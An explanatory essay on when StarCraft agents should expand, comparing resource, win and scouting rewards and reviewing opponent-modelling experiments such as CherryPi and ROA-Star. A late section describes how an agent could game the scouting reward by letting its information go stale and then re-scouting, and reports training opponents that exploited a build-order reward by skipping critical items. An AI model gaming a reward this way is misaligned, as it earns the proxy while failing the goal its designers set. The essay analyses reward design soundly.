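These times are approximate. The worker that constructs the base stops mining and the others lose time walking to it, which slows payback, but the new building can also produce workers, which speeds it up.

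More workers are usually a better investment at first. A worker that mines without crowding earns back its cost in 51 seconds, and *Towards a good StarCraft bot* gives 50 seconds for the original StarCraft. The earlier estimate of 75 seconds used an average that included workers on gas.

In the example with 24 workers, a player who buys the base is eight marines short for the first 71 seconds, is still four short after nearly two minutes, and catches up only after 2 minutes 40 seconds. The player must also defend a second base with this smaller army. In *Game Guide*, Blizzard's introduction to the game's resources, Nebu recommends attacking workers while they mine because they are fully exposed.

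Nebu advises expanding once a base's mineral field begins to fill up with workers. The table suggests this is a good guide to when a new base starts to be profitable. But the rule is based only on the player's own economy, so it doesn't help a player judge whether the new base will survive long enough to return the minerals spent on it.

In a long game every player has to expand eventually, because minerals run out. A base with 10,800 minerals lasts 16 workers about eleven and a half minutes. The hard part is the timing, which also depends on the version of the game. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes* describe a test version that reduces the starting workers from 12 to 8. At 12 seconds per worker, a single main building would need 48 seconds longer to fill the first base with workers.

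### The objection and the evidence for its premises

The objection to using resources as a guide has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The best time to expand differs between opposing strategies.
2. Those strategies can look alike through the fog of war when the player has to decide.
3. Therefore, no rule based only on the player's own resources picks the right time.

AIUR, a program that plays the original StarCraft, provides some direct evidence for the first premise. It chooses among six openings and learns during a competition which ones work against each opponent. *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* lists its results in 90 games against each of 21 other programs. The table gives games won out of games played against four of those programs.

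| Opponent | Fast expansion | Defensive opening | Other openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEbot | 57 of 58 | 2 of 5 | 14 of 27 |
| CruzBot | 30 of 31 | 10 of 12 | 37 of 47 |
| NUSBot | 0 of 4 | 49 of 64 | 7 of 22 |
| ZZZKBot | 0 of 3 | 30 of 73 | 0 of 14 |

AIUR almost always beat ICEbot with fast expansion, but it beat ZZZKBot, a program best known for very early zergling attacks, only with a defensive opening. AIUR soon abandoned openings that lost, so some samples are tiny. Its three losses with fast expansion against ZZZKBot are weak evidence, since an opening that wins 41% of its games loses the first three about one time in five. But AIUR lost all 17 games against ZZZKBot in which it tried anything other than the defensive opening. If the other openings had been as good as the defensive one, this would have happened about once in 8,000 competitions.

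The choice of opening matters less when one player is much stronger. According to *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*, AIUR won 5% of its 102 games against a program called CSE, and only 11% with its best opening.

The second premise is true almost by design. In the original game, a Protoss player can build a second main building very early, an opening called 14 Nexus. Liquipedia's *Terran Counter to 14 Nexus* says opponents will recognize the opening when their scout reaches the site and sees the new building. Without a scout there, a player can't tell whether the opponent bought a base or soldiers.

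Scouting can also mislead. Jay describes a 2009 game in which the professional player Horang2 hid a worker inside the base of his opponent, Light. One of Light's marines checked the northern part of the base and found nothing. Horang2 then moved the worker there and put up buildings for a surprise attack, which won him the game easily.

Ontañón and colleagues separate uncertainty about what is on the map from uncertainty about what the opponent will do next. Scouting reduces the first, but a player can only estimate the opponent's next choice. Even a perfect view of the map would not reveal it, because the opponent may not have decided yet.

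If two strategies look identical, no player can pick the right time to expand against both. A player can at best estimate how likely each strategy is and choose the time that wins most often given that estimate. A rule that uses only the player's own resources does worse because it gives the same answer even when a scout has seen the rush coming.

The argument is also about what the agent bases its decision on, which is separate from what we reward it for. An agent rewarded only for minerals can still use everything its scouts have seen. To evaluate that design, we need to know whether the choice that brings in the most minerals also wins most often.

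### Expanding when a rush is possible

Suppose an agent can either expand at three minutes or delay, while its opponent is either preparing a rush or building up its economy. The table shows the agent's chance of winning in each case, using invented numbers.

| | Opponent rushes | Opponent builds an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Delay | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Let p be the probability that the opponent is preparing a rush. The agent's chances are then

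Expand: 0.30p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 − 0.30p

Delay: 0.60p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.15p

Expanding is better when 0.60 − 0.30p is greater than 0.45 + 0.15p, which is true when p, the probability of a rush, is below 1/3. Expanding lowers the chance of winning by 0.30 against a rush but raises it by only 0.15 against an economic opponent, so the agent should expand only if an economic opponent is more than twice as likely as a rush.

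When p is 1/3, the agent wins half its games with either choice. If it knew for certain what the opponent was doing, it would delay against a rush and expand otherwise, and win 60% of its games. Perfect scouting therefore adds ten percentage points, the most it can add in this example. When the agent is already fairly sure what is coming, scouting is less likely to change its decision, so at p = 0.1 scouting adds only three points.

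Now suppose we reward the agent for the minerals it gathers over the whole game, and the expected totals are as follows.

| | Opponent rushes | Opponent builds an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Delay | 4,000 | 5,000 |

If the agent knows the opponent's plan, this reward leads to the right decision in both cases, because delaying brings in more minerals against a rush and expanding brings in more against an economic opponent. If the agent is unsure of the plan, the reward can lead to the wrong decision. Expanding gains 2,000 minerals if the opponent is building an economy and loses only 500 if a rush is coming, so it brings in more on average until p, the probability of a rush, reaches 0.8.

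| Chance of a rush | Win chance, expand | Win chance, delay | Minerals, expand | Minerals, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 6,300 | 4,800 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,833 | 4,667 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 5,250 | 4,500 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.555 | 4,550 | 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.585 | 3,850 | 4,100 |

When p is between 1/3 and 0.8, an agent that maximises minerals makes the wrong decision even if its belief about the opponent is exactly right. Just below 0.8, the mistake lowers its chance of winning by 21 percentage points. Better scouting would help only if it made the agent nearly certain. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, would not change its decision.

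Such an agent also has little reason to scout. When p is 1/3, perfect knowledge of the opponent's plan would raise its expected total from 5,833 to 6,000 minerals, a gain of 167. If a worker scouts for two minutes and then dies, the agent loses about 118 minerals of mining and needs 50 more to replace the worker, or 168 in all. So the agent would expect slightly more minerals if it kept the worker at home, and it would miss the chance to raise its win rate from 50% to 60%.

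Different figures would move the two limits. The limits would be the same if a wrong expansion lost twice as many minerals as a right one gained, as it does with wins, but there is no particular reason to expect that. A second base that survives can bring in thousands of minerals, but the last few thousand may hardly affect who wins. A base that falls to a rush may make the agent lose the game while reducing its mineral total only a little, because little mining would have happened by then anyway.

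### When the opponent is choosing too

So far, p has been a fixed probability. But a thinking opponent's best choice depends on what it expects the agent to do. If the agent always expands, the opponent should always rush, and the agent wins 30% of the time. If the agent always delays, the opponent should build its economy, and the agent wins 45% of the time.

The agent can do better by choosing at random whether to expand. If it can't scout and expands with probability q, its chance of winning is 0.60 − 0.30q against a rush and 0.45 + 0.15q against an economic opponent. These are equal when q is 1/3, and the agent then wins half its games whatever the opponent does. By the same reasoning, the opponent protects itself by rushing a third of the time, and these two mixed strategies form the game's Nash equilibrium.

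An agent that maximises minerals would do much worse against a clever opponent. If the opponent rushes in slightly less than 80% of games, the agent will keep expanding, even if it estimates that rate correctly, and will win only about 36% of its games. An opponent that rushed every time would be less successful, because the agent would start to delay expanding and win 60%.

Jay describes more choices in the real game. If the opponent has just expanded, a player can expand too, to keep up, or attack at once while the opponent's army is stretched. He adds technology as a third use for the same money. The extra options make the best mixture harder to calculate.

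### Do strategies really beat each other in cycles?

In the invented game, the best reply to expanding is a rush, the best reply to a rush is to delay, the best reply to delaying is to build an economy, and the best reply to building an economy is to expand. Researchers have looked for similar cycles in matches between StarCraft programs. *Rock, Paper, StarCraft* (Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice among several programs from a 2015 competition as a game in itself, with each program as a strategy. *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) reports that some of the programs interacted like rock, paper and scissors.

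With learning switched off, and over 100 matches for each pair on a single map, Skynet won 84% of its matches against CruzBot, CruzBot won 74% against Xelnaga, and Xelnaga won 73% against Skynet. A player who has to pick one in advance should therefore randomize, and at equilibrium would pick Xelnaga about 42% of the time, Skynet 30% and CruzBot 28%. Xelnaga gets the largest share because it beats Skynet, whose advantage over CruzBot is the largest of the three.

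However, the cycle appears only if we leave out the strongest programs. UAlbertaBot, from the same competition, won at least 92% of its matches against each of the seven other Protoss programs in the set. With UAlbertaBot available, the equilibrium is to choose it every time. The programs also differ in how well they fight and manage their workers, so a program can win for reasons other than its strategy. In the discussion thread *Nash equilibriums* (2011), Dave Churchill, who wrote UAlbertaBot, called this kind of calculation "pretty much just a novelty" because it doesn't consider how the games are played.

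AIUR's results are better evidence on this point because the same program played every opening. They show that the best opening changes with the opponent, which is enough for the objection to hold. They don't show a full cycle, because AIUR's opponents weren't choosing from the same six openings.

Tavares also built MegaBot, a program to test whether choosing well is an advantage. It contained three existing programs, none of them dominant, and learned from its results which one to use. MegaBot outperformed each of the three and finished in the top half of two competitions. It couldn't finish higher because none of the three could beat the strongest competitors.

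All these programs were weak by human standards. In 2015, according to Jay, an expert player made the three best programs look helpless. We therefore can't infer from their results how strongly cycles affect games between experts. Robertson and Watson describe StarCraft as a game without any dominant strategy, but this is a general judgement about its design, and they don't support it with measurements.

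### Would looking further ahead fix a resource reward?

One reply to the objection is that a base lost to a rush stops producing minerals, so an agent that maximises minerals over a long enough period has an incentive to delay expanding when a rush is likely, and can learn to do so. On this reply, both premises of the objection are true, but they don't justify dismissing resource rewards. The agent's current stock may reveal nothing about the opponent, but the minerals it can expect to gather later depend heavily on the opponent.

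An agent that looks ahead to the end of the game does take rushes into account. The invented totals include the minerals lost to a successful rush, so the agent delays expanding when it is sure one is coming. But it still expands too often when it is unsure, because the totals measure minerals rather than the chance of winning.

A reward for winning does correct it, if it is large enough. Suppose the agent gets one point per mineral and W points for a win. Expanding then gains 2,000 + 0.15W points against an economic opponent and loses 500 + 0.30W against a rush, so the agent expands when p is below

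(2,000 + 0.15W) / (2,500 + 0.45W)

When W is 10,000, which is more than the agent gathers even in the best case, the limit is still 0.5. When W is 50,000, the limit is 0.38, close to the correct 1/3. The agent then decides mostly by the outcome reward, and the minerals distort its decision only slightly.

The reply also works only if the agent gives enough weight to rewards far in the future. The new base in the earlier calculation takes 160 seconds to pay back, or 448 decisions at the rate of the 2017 agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away is worth about 1% of its undiscounted value, so both the future income and the loss of the base would have little effect on the agent's decisions. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is worth about 64%.

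### Is a fixed timing good enough?

One can also challenge the first premise. The best time to expand may differ between opponents, but this doesn't matter if one timing does well against nearly all the opponents an agent will meet. Nebu's rule of expanding when the mineral field fills up is popular advice, presumably because it works reasonably often.

The invented example supports this reply. If only 10% of opponents rush, an agent that always expands wins 57% of its games, and one with perfect scouting wins 60%. Even at the worst mixture of opponents, the better of the two fixed choices is only ten percentage points behind perfect scouting. The equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, uses no information about the opponent. An agent could follow it by waiting until it has enough workers and then deciding at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to expand.

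An agent can play reasonably well with a rule based on its own resources, so the objection is wrong if it means that such rules always lead to bad play. But by scouting and responding to its opponent, the agent could win 60% of its games instead of 50%, which is a large difference between otherwise evenly matched players.

How well a fixed choice works also depends on how well the designer knows the opponents. If the share of opponents that rush rises from 10% to 50%, always expanding wins 45% of matches and always delaying wins 52.5%. An opponent that notices the pattern can push the agent's win rate down to 30%. Something similar happened among the 2015 programs. Choosing NUSBot against Skynet won 94% of matches with learning switched off, but only 32% when the programs could learn from earlier matches, because Skynet found a way to beat NUSBot.

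Results from Tavares and colleagues suggest that an agent can benefit from departing from the equilibrium to exploit opponents who choose badly. In the invented game, an agent that always delays wins 52.5% of games against an opponent that rushes half the time, compared with 50% for the equilibrium strategy. A fixed choice is therefore better against a known population, as long as the population hasn't changed since the designer measured it.

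### Can wins and losses teach the agent to read the opponent?

Opponent strategies that look alike at one moment may have looked different earlier, or may look different after some scouting. An agent trained on the outcome reward can learn to use those clues without being told what a rush is. If it loses more often when it expands after seeing few enemy workers, training makes it less likely to expand in that situation.

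Averaging over all opponents may make an important decision look trivial. Suppose a third of the opponents in the example rush and the agent can't tell them from the others. Expanding and delaying both win 50% of the time, so no number of games can show that either is better. If a scout reliably reveals a rush, the agent can compare win rates of 30% and 60% in those games, and about 20 games with each choice are enough to detect the difference with ordinary statistical confidence. Against economic opponents, detecting the difference between 60% and 45% takes about 80 games with each choice. The earlier case, in which expanding raised the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, took about 5,000.

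This reply succeeds in principle. The objection rules out only rules that ignore the opponent, so an outcome reward could still teach the agent to make this decision well. In practice, this is hard because the agent has to learn to scout and to use what it sees at the same time. Scouting wins no extra games until the agent adapts its plans to what it sees, and the agent can't learn how to adapt them until it has scouted often enough. Random exploration can get past this, but it may take far more games than the 20 or 80 above, which assume that the agent already scouts.

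The agent also needs to train against opponents with a range of strategies. If it trains only against opponents that build up their economies, expanding always improves its chance of winning, so it will learn to expand every time, even with a perfect outcome reward.

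## Inferring the opponent's strategy through the fog of war

An agent trained only on wins and losses has to learn on its own that glimpsing the enemy base is useful. A designer can help by adding an opponent model, a learned predictor of the opponent's hidden units, buildings or strategy. The model uses what the agent has seen to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each thing the opponent may be doing.

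### One scouting report

In the expansion example, the agent should expand when the chance of a rush is below 1/3. Suppose one opponent in five rushes, and the agent sends a worker to look. The worker finds two barracks and no second base. Let's say a scout finds this in 80% of the games where a rush is coming and in 20% of the others, where the opponent is just slow to expand. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a rush:

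(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

The chance has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, so the agent should now delay. Delaying wins 52.5% of these games, while expanding would win 45%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the report, the odds of a rush were 1 to 4. The report is four times as likely if a rush is coming as if one isn't, so it makes the odds even. The limit of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1 to 2, so a report less than twice as likely under a rush would not change the decision.

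The scout brings back the worrying report in 32% of games. In the other 68%, the chance of a rush falls to about 6%, and the agent expands, as it would have without scouting. Over all games the agent wins 56.4%, compared with 54% if it never scouts and 60% if it always knows the opponent's plan. So a fairly reliable scout adds 2.4 percentage points to the win rate, before subtracting what the agent loses by sending a worker to scout. Detecting a gain this small would take about 3,300 games with the scout and as many without, and few of the experiments below are that large.

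### Learning the numbers from replays

The calculation requires estimates of how common each strategy is and how likely each sighting is if the opponent is using that strategy. Researchers get both from recordings of human games. *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (Synnaeve and Bessière, 2011) uses incomplete and unreliable observations to predict which buildings an opponent has constructed. *A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games*, by the same researchers, predicts the opponent's first strategy.

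Recordings of games aren't labelled with the strategy used, so Synnaeve and Bessière labelled them semi-automatically. They picked out key features of each opening and used expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing each game's label and re-estimating what games with that label look like. They tested the predictions on games held out of training and planned to build the model into their competition program.

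In 2012, Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues pointed out in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* that most earlier predictors relied on facts a player could hardly observe, such as exactly when the opponent built something. They counted Synnaeve and Bessière's model as an exception. It gives zero probability to any set of buildings that contradicts what the scout saw, but it doesn't count failing to see a building as a contradiction. Under this rule, searching the whole base without finding a barracks gives the model no evidence about whether the opponent has one.

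Hostetler and colleagues therefore modelled the scouting as well as the strategy. Their model divides the opening into 30-second steps. At each step the opponent is in one of 30 hidden, unlabelled strategy states, which the model learned from recordings. Each state has its own probabilities of producing each kind of unit, and the units accumulate. The number a scout sees depends on how much of the opponent's main base and likely second base it has covered in that step. The model also allows for units that stay together. Workers cluster around the minerals, for example, so a scout usually sees most of them or none.

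To infer what is hidden, the program keeps a large number of guesses about the strategy so far and gives more weight to those that explain the sightings well. This method is called a particle filter. (Other researchers have used particle filters for the narrower job of estimating where enemy units went after a brief sighting, according to *STARDATA* (2017), a collection of StarCraft recordings.)

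A failed search is stronger evidence that a building doesn't exist when the building is easy to find. In Hostetler and colleagues' data, when a Robotics Facility existed, players scouted it with probability 0.37. For a Robotics Support Bay, the probability was only 0.18. Suppose the agent thinks each building has a 0.5 chance of existing, and one average search finds neither. The chance of a Robotics Facility falls to 0.39, and that of a Support Bay to 0.45. A more thorough search that also found neither would lower both further.

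The researchers tested how well the model could infer what the Protoss player had in 509 professional-style matches between Protoss and Terran, collected from a fan site. They compared it with a simple method that predicts the average count for that moment in the game. From the start of scouting, the model was better at estimating the numbers of the two basic kinds of soldier. For most of the opening it was worse at estimating the number of workers, because nearly everyone builds workers as fast as possible and the average is hard to beat. This fits the objection to resource counts, since an opponent's early worker count is weak evidence of their plan.

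In one game, the Protoss player planned to fly a Reaver, a slow and powerful unit, behind the Terran base to kill workers. Hostetler and colleagues describe this attack as potentially devastating but easy to stop if the defender expects it. At step 6 the Terran scout saw a Robotics Facility, which fits the Reaver plan but also the more usual plan of building an Observatory. The model assigned a higher probability to the Observatory. At step 10 the scout returned and saw a Support Bay, whose only purpose is to make Reavers possible, and the probability of a Reaver rose considerably. The player built the Reaver at step 11, about 30 seconds after this clear warning. The researchers chose this game partly because the scouting was unusually good. They measured only the errors in the predictions and didn't have a program play with them, so we can't tell from the study how many games such a warning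 would save.

### Switching plans in the original StarCraft

Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018) tested an opponent model in play in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*. Their program, CherryPi, plays Zerg in Brood War, the expansion to the original game. It has 25 handwritten build orders, which also cover when to open new bases and whether to attack. Every five seconds, a neural network estimates the chance of winning with each build order, and the program switches if another one's estimate is at least 0.01 higher than the current one's.

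The network learned these estimates only from the results of games. It trained first on 2.8 million games in which the program switched build orders at random, then practised with its own choices. An outcome reward is much less of a problem here than in the 2017 experiments, because the agent makes one choice from a short list of workable plans.

The opponent model is a second output of the same network. It predicts how many units of each type the opponent has, including hidden ones. This extra prediction is called an auxiliary task. The game software supplies the true numbers during training, so the network learns to detect signs of hidden units. A designer could instead train a separate predictor and feed its estimates to the agent. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) describes networks of this kind, trained on human games to estimate the hidden and future state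 of the map.

Gehring and colleagues tested four versions of the switching program. Two received only the enemy units currently in view, and two also received a list of enemy units seen earlier and not known to be dead. The table gives the percentage of games won against the training opponents and against two programs that were new to the network.

| Program | Training opponents | Locutus (new) | McRave (new) |
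|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 79.3 | 38.7 | 55.6 |
| Switching, units in view | 87.8 | 63.5 | 70.6 |
| The same, with the auxiliary task | 87.9 | 57.9 | 72.3 |
| Switching, units in view or remembered | 88.6 | 58.7 | 69.3 |
| The same, with the auxiliary task | 88.8 | 60.0 | 72.5 |

Switching greatly improves the win rate, adding about 20 percentage points or more against Locutus. The auxiliary task adds at most 0.2 points against the training opponents. Against the new opponents, its effects are −5.6, +1.3, +1.7 and +3.2 points, which average almost zero, and win rates vary by three to eight points between repeated sets of games. In two games that the researchers plotted, the predicted unit counts closely followed the real ones, but CherryPi lost one of the two.

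The effect was probably small because the network already had a memory component that carried information from one observation to the next. If a certain sighting usually comes before a defeat, the network can learn this from the results of games, without predicting unit counts. Xu and colleagues relied on the same kind of memory to handle fog of war in LastOrder, with no opponent model. LastOrder won 83% of games against the programs from the 2017 competition, which it had also trained against.

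Even the gain from switching may not come entirely from responding to the opponent. The tests started from each available build order, good or bad, and the program that couldn't switch had to keep the one it was given. A program that always changed to the best all-round build order after a few minutes, without looking at the opponent, would also do better than one that couldn't switch. Gehring and colleagues didn't test such a program, so we can't say how much of the 20 points came from responding to the opponent.

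The network also normally takes over only after six minutes, because it has too few observations before then. The opening that the program started with still determines whether it expands at three minutes.

### How ROA-Star learns to scout

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, presented by a team at Tencent in 2023, introduces ROA-Star, an agent that models its opponent. ROA-Star builds on AlphaStar's training method, in which agents first imitate human players and then play against a population of other agents. The team had noticed that in its published games AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and lost to uncommon attacks such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons beside the enemy base.

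ROA-Star's opponent model has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives everything the agent has seen so far of the opponent's army, buildings and technology. The researchers removed the agent's own units from this input to focus the encoder on the opponent. The encoder compresses the sightings into a short list of numbers, h, that summarises the opponent's strategy. It gives a mean and a variance for each number, so h can also represent uncertainty.

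The decoder receives only h and has to predict what the agent can't see. It estimates how many of each building and unit the opponent has, in ranges such as "3 or 4", and which technologies the opponent is researching. It also predicts whether important buildings are in the opponent's base or somewhere unexpected, which often means a surprise attack. These predictions can be accurate only if h contains the information.

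The two parts train together on 120,938 recorded Protoss games between strong human players, in which the truth is known. Training minimises

−(average log-probability given to the truth) + β · KL(h, standard normal)

The first term is large when the predictions are wrong. The second, the KL divergence, is large when the distribution of h is far from a standard bell curve. This term discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help the predictions, and β sets how strongly. The model was tested on 3,000 other human games using average precision, which measures how well it ranks true cases above false ones rather than how often it is right. It scored 0.73 for technologies under research and 0.75 for buildings in unexpected places, averaged over the kinds of technology and building.

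The encoder then stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives the summary h as an additional input and can react to it as it reacts to its own mineral count.

A summary of what the agent has seen is of limited use if it never looks, so Huang and colleagues also gave it a reward for scouting. During training they can compare the decoder's predictions with the truth. If P is the probability the decoder gives to a true fact, the error for that fact is −log P, and the total error H adds these up. Every 30 seconds the agent receives

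r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

where t_min is the moment in the following 30 seconds when the error is lowest. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which allows it to train invisible soldiers, and the decoder gives this a probability of 10%. The error is 2.30. A scout finds the building, the probability rises to 95%, and the error drops to 0.05. The agent earns 2.25 for this one discovery.

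### What the ablation found

To measure what the opponent model adds, the researchers trained two agents for five days each, one with AlphaStar's method and the other with the same method plus the encoder and the scouting reward. Both agents then played against four opponents, each trained to follow one fixed strategy. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Opponent's strategy | Without the opponent model | With it |
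|---|---|---|
| Attack with Void Rays, a kind of aircraft | 54 | 60 |
| Invisible soldiers from a hidden Dark Shrine | 50 | 56 |
| Stalkers, soldiers that can teleport short distances | 22 | 52 |
| Attack with Disruptors, which fire explosive charges | 48 | 58 |

Huang and colleagues don't say how many games these percentages come from. All eight are even numbers, which suggests 50 games each, since the chance of that would be only 1 in 256 if each came from 100 games. If so, luck could easily produce the gains of 6 and 10 points but is very unlikely to produce the gain of 30. The rise in the average over all four opponents, from 43.5% to 56.5%, is probably real too.

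The opponent model changed the agent's behaviour in sensible ways. Both agents preferred the same opening, but the one with the opponent model departed from it more readily, even in its choice of first advanced building. Against the Stalkers it more often opened with a Robotics Facility, and against the invisible soldiers it built more cannons. When the two agents played each other 2,000 times, the one with the opponent model discovered new enemy buildings much sooner.

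The experiment has several limits. All the agents played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. The comparison agent was the researchers' own copy of AlphaStar. It trained for only five days, on much less hardware than the original, which trained for 44 days. A fully trained AlphaStar might have learned more of this by itself. The researchers also added the encoder and the scouting reward together, so we can't tell which one helped.

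The full ROA-Star trained for 50 days and won 32 of 60 games against three leading professionals, playing 20 against each. Its win rate fell as the players studied it and tried other strategies. But this version also had better training opponents, which looked for its weaknesses in more varied ways, so the result isn't evidence for the opponent model in particular.

### How an agent could cheat the scouting reward

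Like a resource reward, the scouting reward is an intermediate proxy for winning, but it rewards gathering information. It's a better guide to the decision to expand than a mineral count, because scouting can reveal a rush. But the agent still earns it for something other than winning, and the formula has some loopholes.

The clearest problem is that the agent is rewarded when its prediction error falls but not penalized when it rises. Suppose one agent keeps a scout in the enemy base and holds the error at 1. Another looks away until the error reaches 3, then takes a quick look that brings it back to 1, and repeats this every minute. The second agent earns 2 a minute and the first earns nothing, although the first is always at least as well informed. The cyclist in the theory of shaping exploits the same flaw by repeatedly riding away from the goal and back, whereas this agent repeatedly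 lets its information go out of date and then updates it.

Huang and colleagues left out a penalty for rising error because the error grows anyway as a game becomes more complicated. They could have included it safely with potential-based shaping. The potential would be −H, set to zero when the game ends, so the penalty for each rise would cancel the reward for the next fall and both agents would receive the same total. The agent would then scout only as much as scouting helps it win. But the penalties would make many of its steps look bad early in training, so the reward might do less to get scouting started.

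A second weakness is that the error includes facts whether or not they matter to the agent's decisions. In the earlier example, when there is no rush, a report that lowers the estimated chance of one from 0.2 to 0.06 earns a reward, even though the agent was going to expand anyway. An agent can also earn a reward without scouting by letting the enemy army come to it, since an attacking army is easy to see. Finally, a longer game gives the agent more 30-second periods in which to earn rewards. The strength of these incentives depends on how large the scouting reward is compared with the reward for winning.

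There is no sign that ROA-Star did these things. It found enemy buildings sooner, which would be unlikely if it were avoiding looking for them, and its win rate went up. But the same researchers did find agents exploiting a different reward. Some of ROA-Star's training opponents had to follow a given build order and earned more the closer they came to it. They produced the common soldiers on the list and skipped the critical items. On six difficult build orders, they never learned to complete the list, even after 400 million steps. Huang and colleagues then changed the reward so that an agent earned nothing after its first mistake, and added a correction towards the missing item. With both changes, agents that got everything before the last item right went on to produce that item in 50% to 80% of cases.

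### A strategist that chooses orders

Leenders and colleagues separated inference from execution in their microRTS agent. One part, the strategist, decides which orders to give, and another, the executor, controls the units according to those orders. Each order combines one choice from each of four lists, covering the economy, the type of army, its posture (attack or defend, for example) and the workers' behaviour, which gives 192 possible orders.

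The strategist first works out which known opponent it seems to be facing. It notes whether it has seen enemy barracks, which types of soldier it has seen, roughly how many workers there are, whether they attack, and how late it is in the game. During training, it counts how often each such set of evidence e occurs with each opponent r. Its belief is then

b(r) = (n(e, r) + 0.5) / (sum of n(e, r′) over all R opponents + 0.5R)

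The added 0.5 prevents the strategist from ruling out an opponent just because the evidence hasn't yet appeared with that opponent. If the evidence is new, the strategist assigns every opponent the same probability. It treats an unfamiliar opponent as a mixture of the familiar ones.

For example, suppose the only known opponents are CoacAI and the agent from the Gym-μRTS study, and the current evidence has occurred 30 times with CoacAI and 9 times with the other agent. The belief that the opponent is CoacAI is then 30.5/40, or 0.76. In Leenders and colleagues' tests, an army of light soldiers scored 0.73 against CoacAI and 0.83 against the other agent, while ranged soldiers scored 1.00 and 0.25. Weighting these scores by the belief gives 0.75 for light soldiers and 0.82 for ranged soldiers, so the strategist should order ranged soldiers. If the belief is below 0.68, it should order light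 soldiers, just as the agent in the expansion example should switch plans when the chance of a rush passes 1/3.

The researchers compared this system with an ordinary agent that received no orders but trained for the same number of steps against the same opponents. They also tested the executor without the strategist, keeping one economy and army order for the whole game. They picked this order separately for each opponent, after 20 trial games with each option. The table shows the percentage of decided games won against the five opponents they ranked strongest. ObiBotKenobi and RAISocketAI were new to all three systems.

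| Opponent | Ordinary agent | With strategist | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI (new) | 1 | 34 | 47 |
| TMA, 2024 competition winner | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Gym-μRTS agent | 61 | 93 | 90 |
| ObiBotKenobi (new) | 55 | 97 | 100 |
| Mayari | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The system with the strategist did far better than the ordinary agent against both new opponents. But fixed orders did about as well, and no difference between the last two columns is statistically significant, so the improvement didn't come from adapting during the game. Leenders and colleagues attribute the improvement to the executor, which had trained with many different orders and played better than the ordinary agent once it received a good one.

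The researchers knew the opponent when they chose the fixed orders, which may have given those orders an unfair advantage. The paper's stricter comparison uses a single order for every opponent, to grow the economy and build light soldiers. That order scored 0.921 on average over twelve opponents, while the best order for each opponent averaged 0.954. Most of the difference came from CoacAI, and some of it was luck, because the best of 18 noisy scores tends to be too high. When the researchers chose the orders on half of the games and scored them on the other half, choosing a separate order for each opponent lowered the average by 0.011. On this map, even a perfect opponent model would have added almost nothing.

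The strategist opened every game with the same order and, a few hundred steps later, usually told the executor to grow the economy. Against Mayari, it instead ordered a second barracks in 94 of 100 games. It consistently changed the type of army against only one opponent, CoacAI, switching to ranged soldiers in all 100 games before the executor had built a barracks. The ordinary agent, which had no opponent model, varied its army much more, often badly. Against ObiBotKenobi, it built mostly ranged soldiers, an army with which the executor scored only 0.11.

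Two of the four lists of orders had no detectable effect. Orders about posture met their success targets without making the army advance, as the earlier test showed. Similarly, an order to harass the enemy with workers succeeded 79% of the time but brought no more workers into the enemy's half of the map than an order to stay home. The strategist wins exactly as often with these orders as with the default, so it has no reason to choose them. In 1,200 games, it never changed the posture and changed the workers' orders in only four. These two lists were therefore useless for responding to an opponent, whatever the strategist inferred.

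The games also had no fog of war, so the strategist could see the evidence and had only to infer what kind of opponent would produce it. The experiment used one map and one training run for each system, which makes it a weak test of inference, but it does show how win rates can mislead. Without the fixed orders for comparison, the rise from 55% to 97% against ObiBotKenobi would have looked like a success for the opponent model.

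### Why the results differ

Of the experiments in which an agent played with an opponent model, only ROA-Star's showed a clear gain from the model. Gehring and colleagues measured no benefit from their auxiliary task, even though their games had fog of war and the best build order depended on the opponent.

One possible explanation is that ROA-Star was rewarded for scouting. CherryPi's network chose between build orders and had no such reward, so better predictions could only help it interpret what it happened to see. If so, the scouting reward produced most of ROA-Star's gain and the encoder rather little. Another possibility is that CherryPi's network had enough practice without the predictions. It had millions of games in which to learn a choice between 25 plans, which may be enough to learn the important signs from wins and losses. ROA-Star also had to learn to control every unit, and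 with five days of training, a ready-made summary of the opponent may have saved it a lot of time. In that case the gain would shrink with longer training. Testing these explanations would require training ROA-Star with only the encoder and with only the reward, for much longer than five days.

None of the experiments tests the decision to expand at three minutes. Huang and colleagues plotted the encoder's summaries for games against four different opponents. After 30 seconds the summaries were indistinguishable, because all four opponents had built only workers. At three minutes they still overlapped, because the opponents had similar soldiers even though they had chosen different advanced buildings. The summaries were clearly separate at six minutes, which is also when CherryPi's network begins to choose. An agent with a model like these would have to base its first decision about expanding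 largely on how common rushes are, unless it had earlier or better scouting than these models had.

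## What the strongest agents were trained on

AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019 without any reward for gathering resources. It first learned to win by copying people, then improved by playing other agents and learning from the results. In 2026, an agent for Generals.io, a simpler strategy game with fog of war, beat the best human players after training only on a reward for winning or losing, without any human games. Neither agent had a separate model of its opponent, so both had to use wins and losses to learn when an investment is worth the risk.

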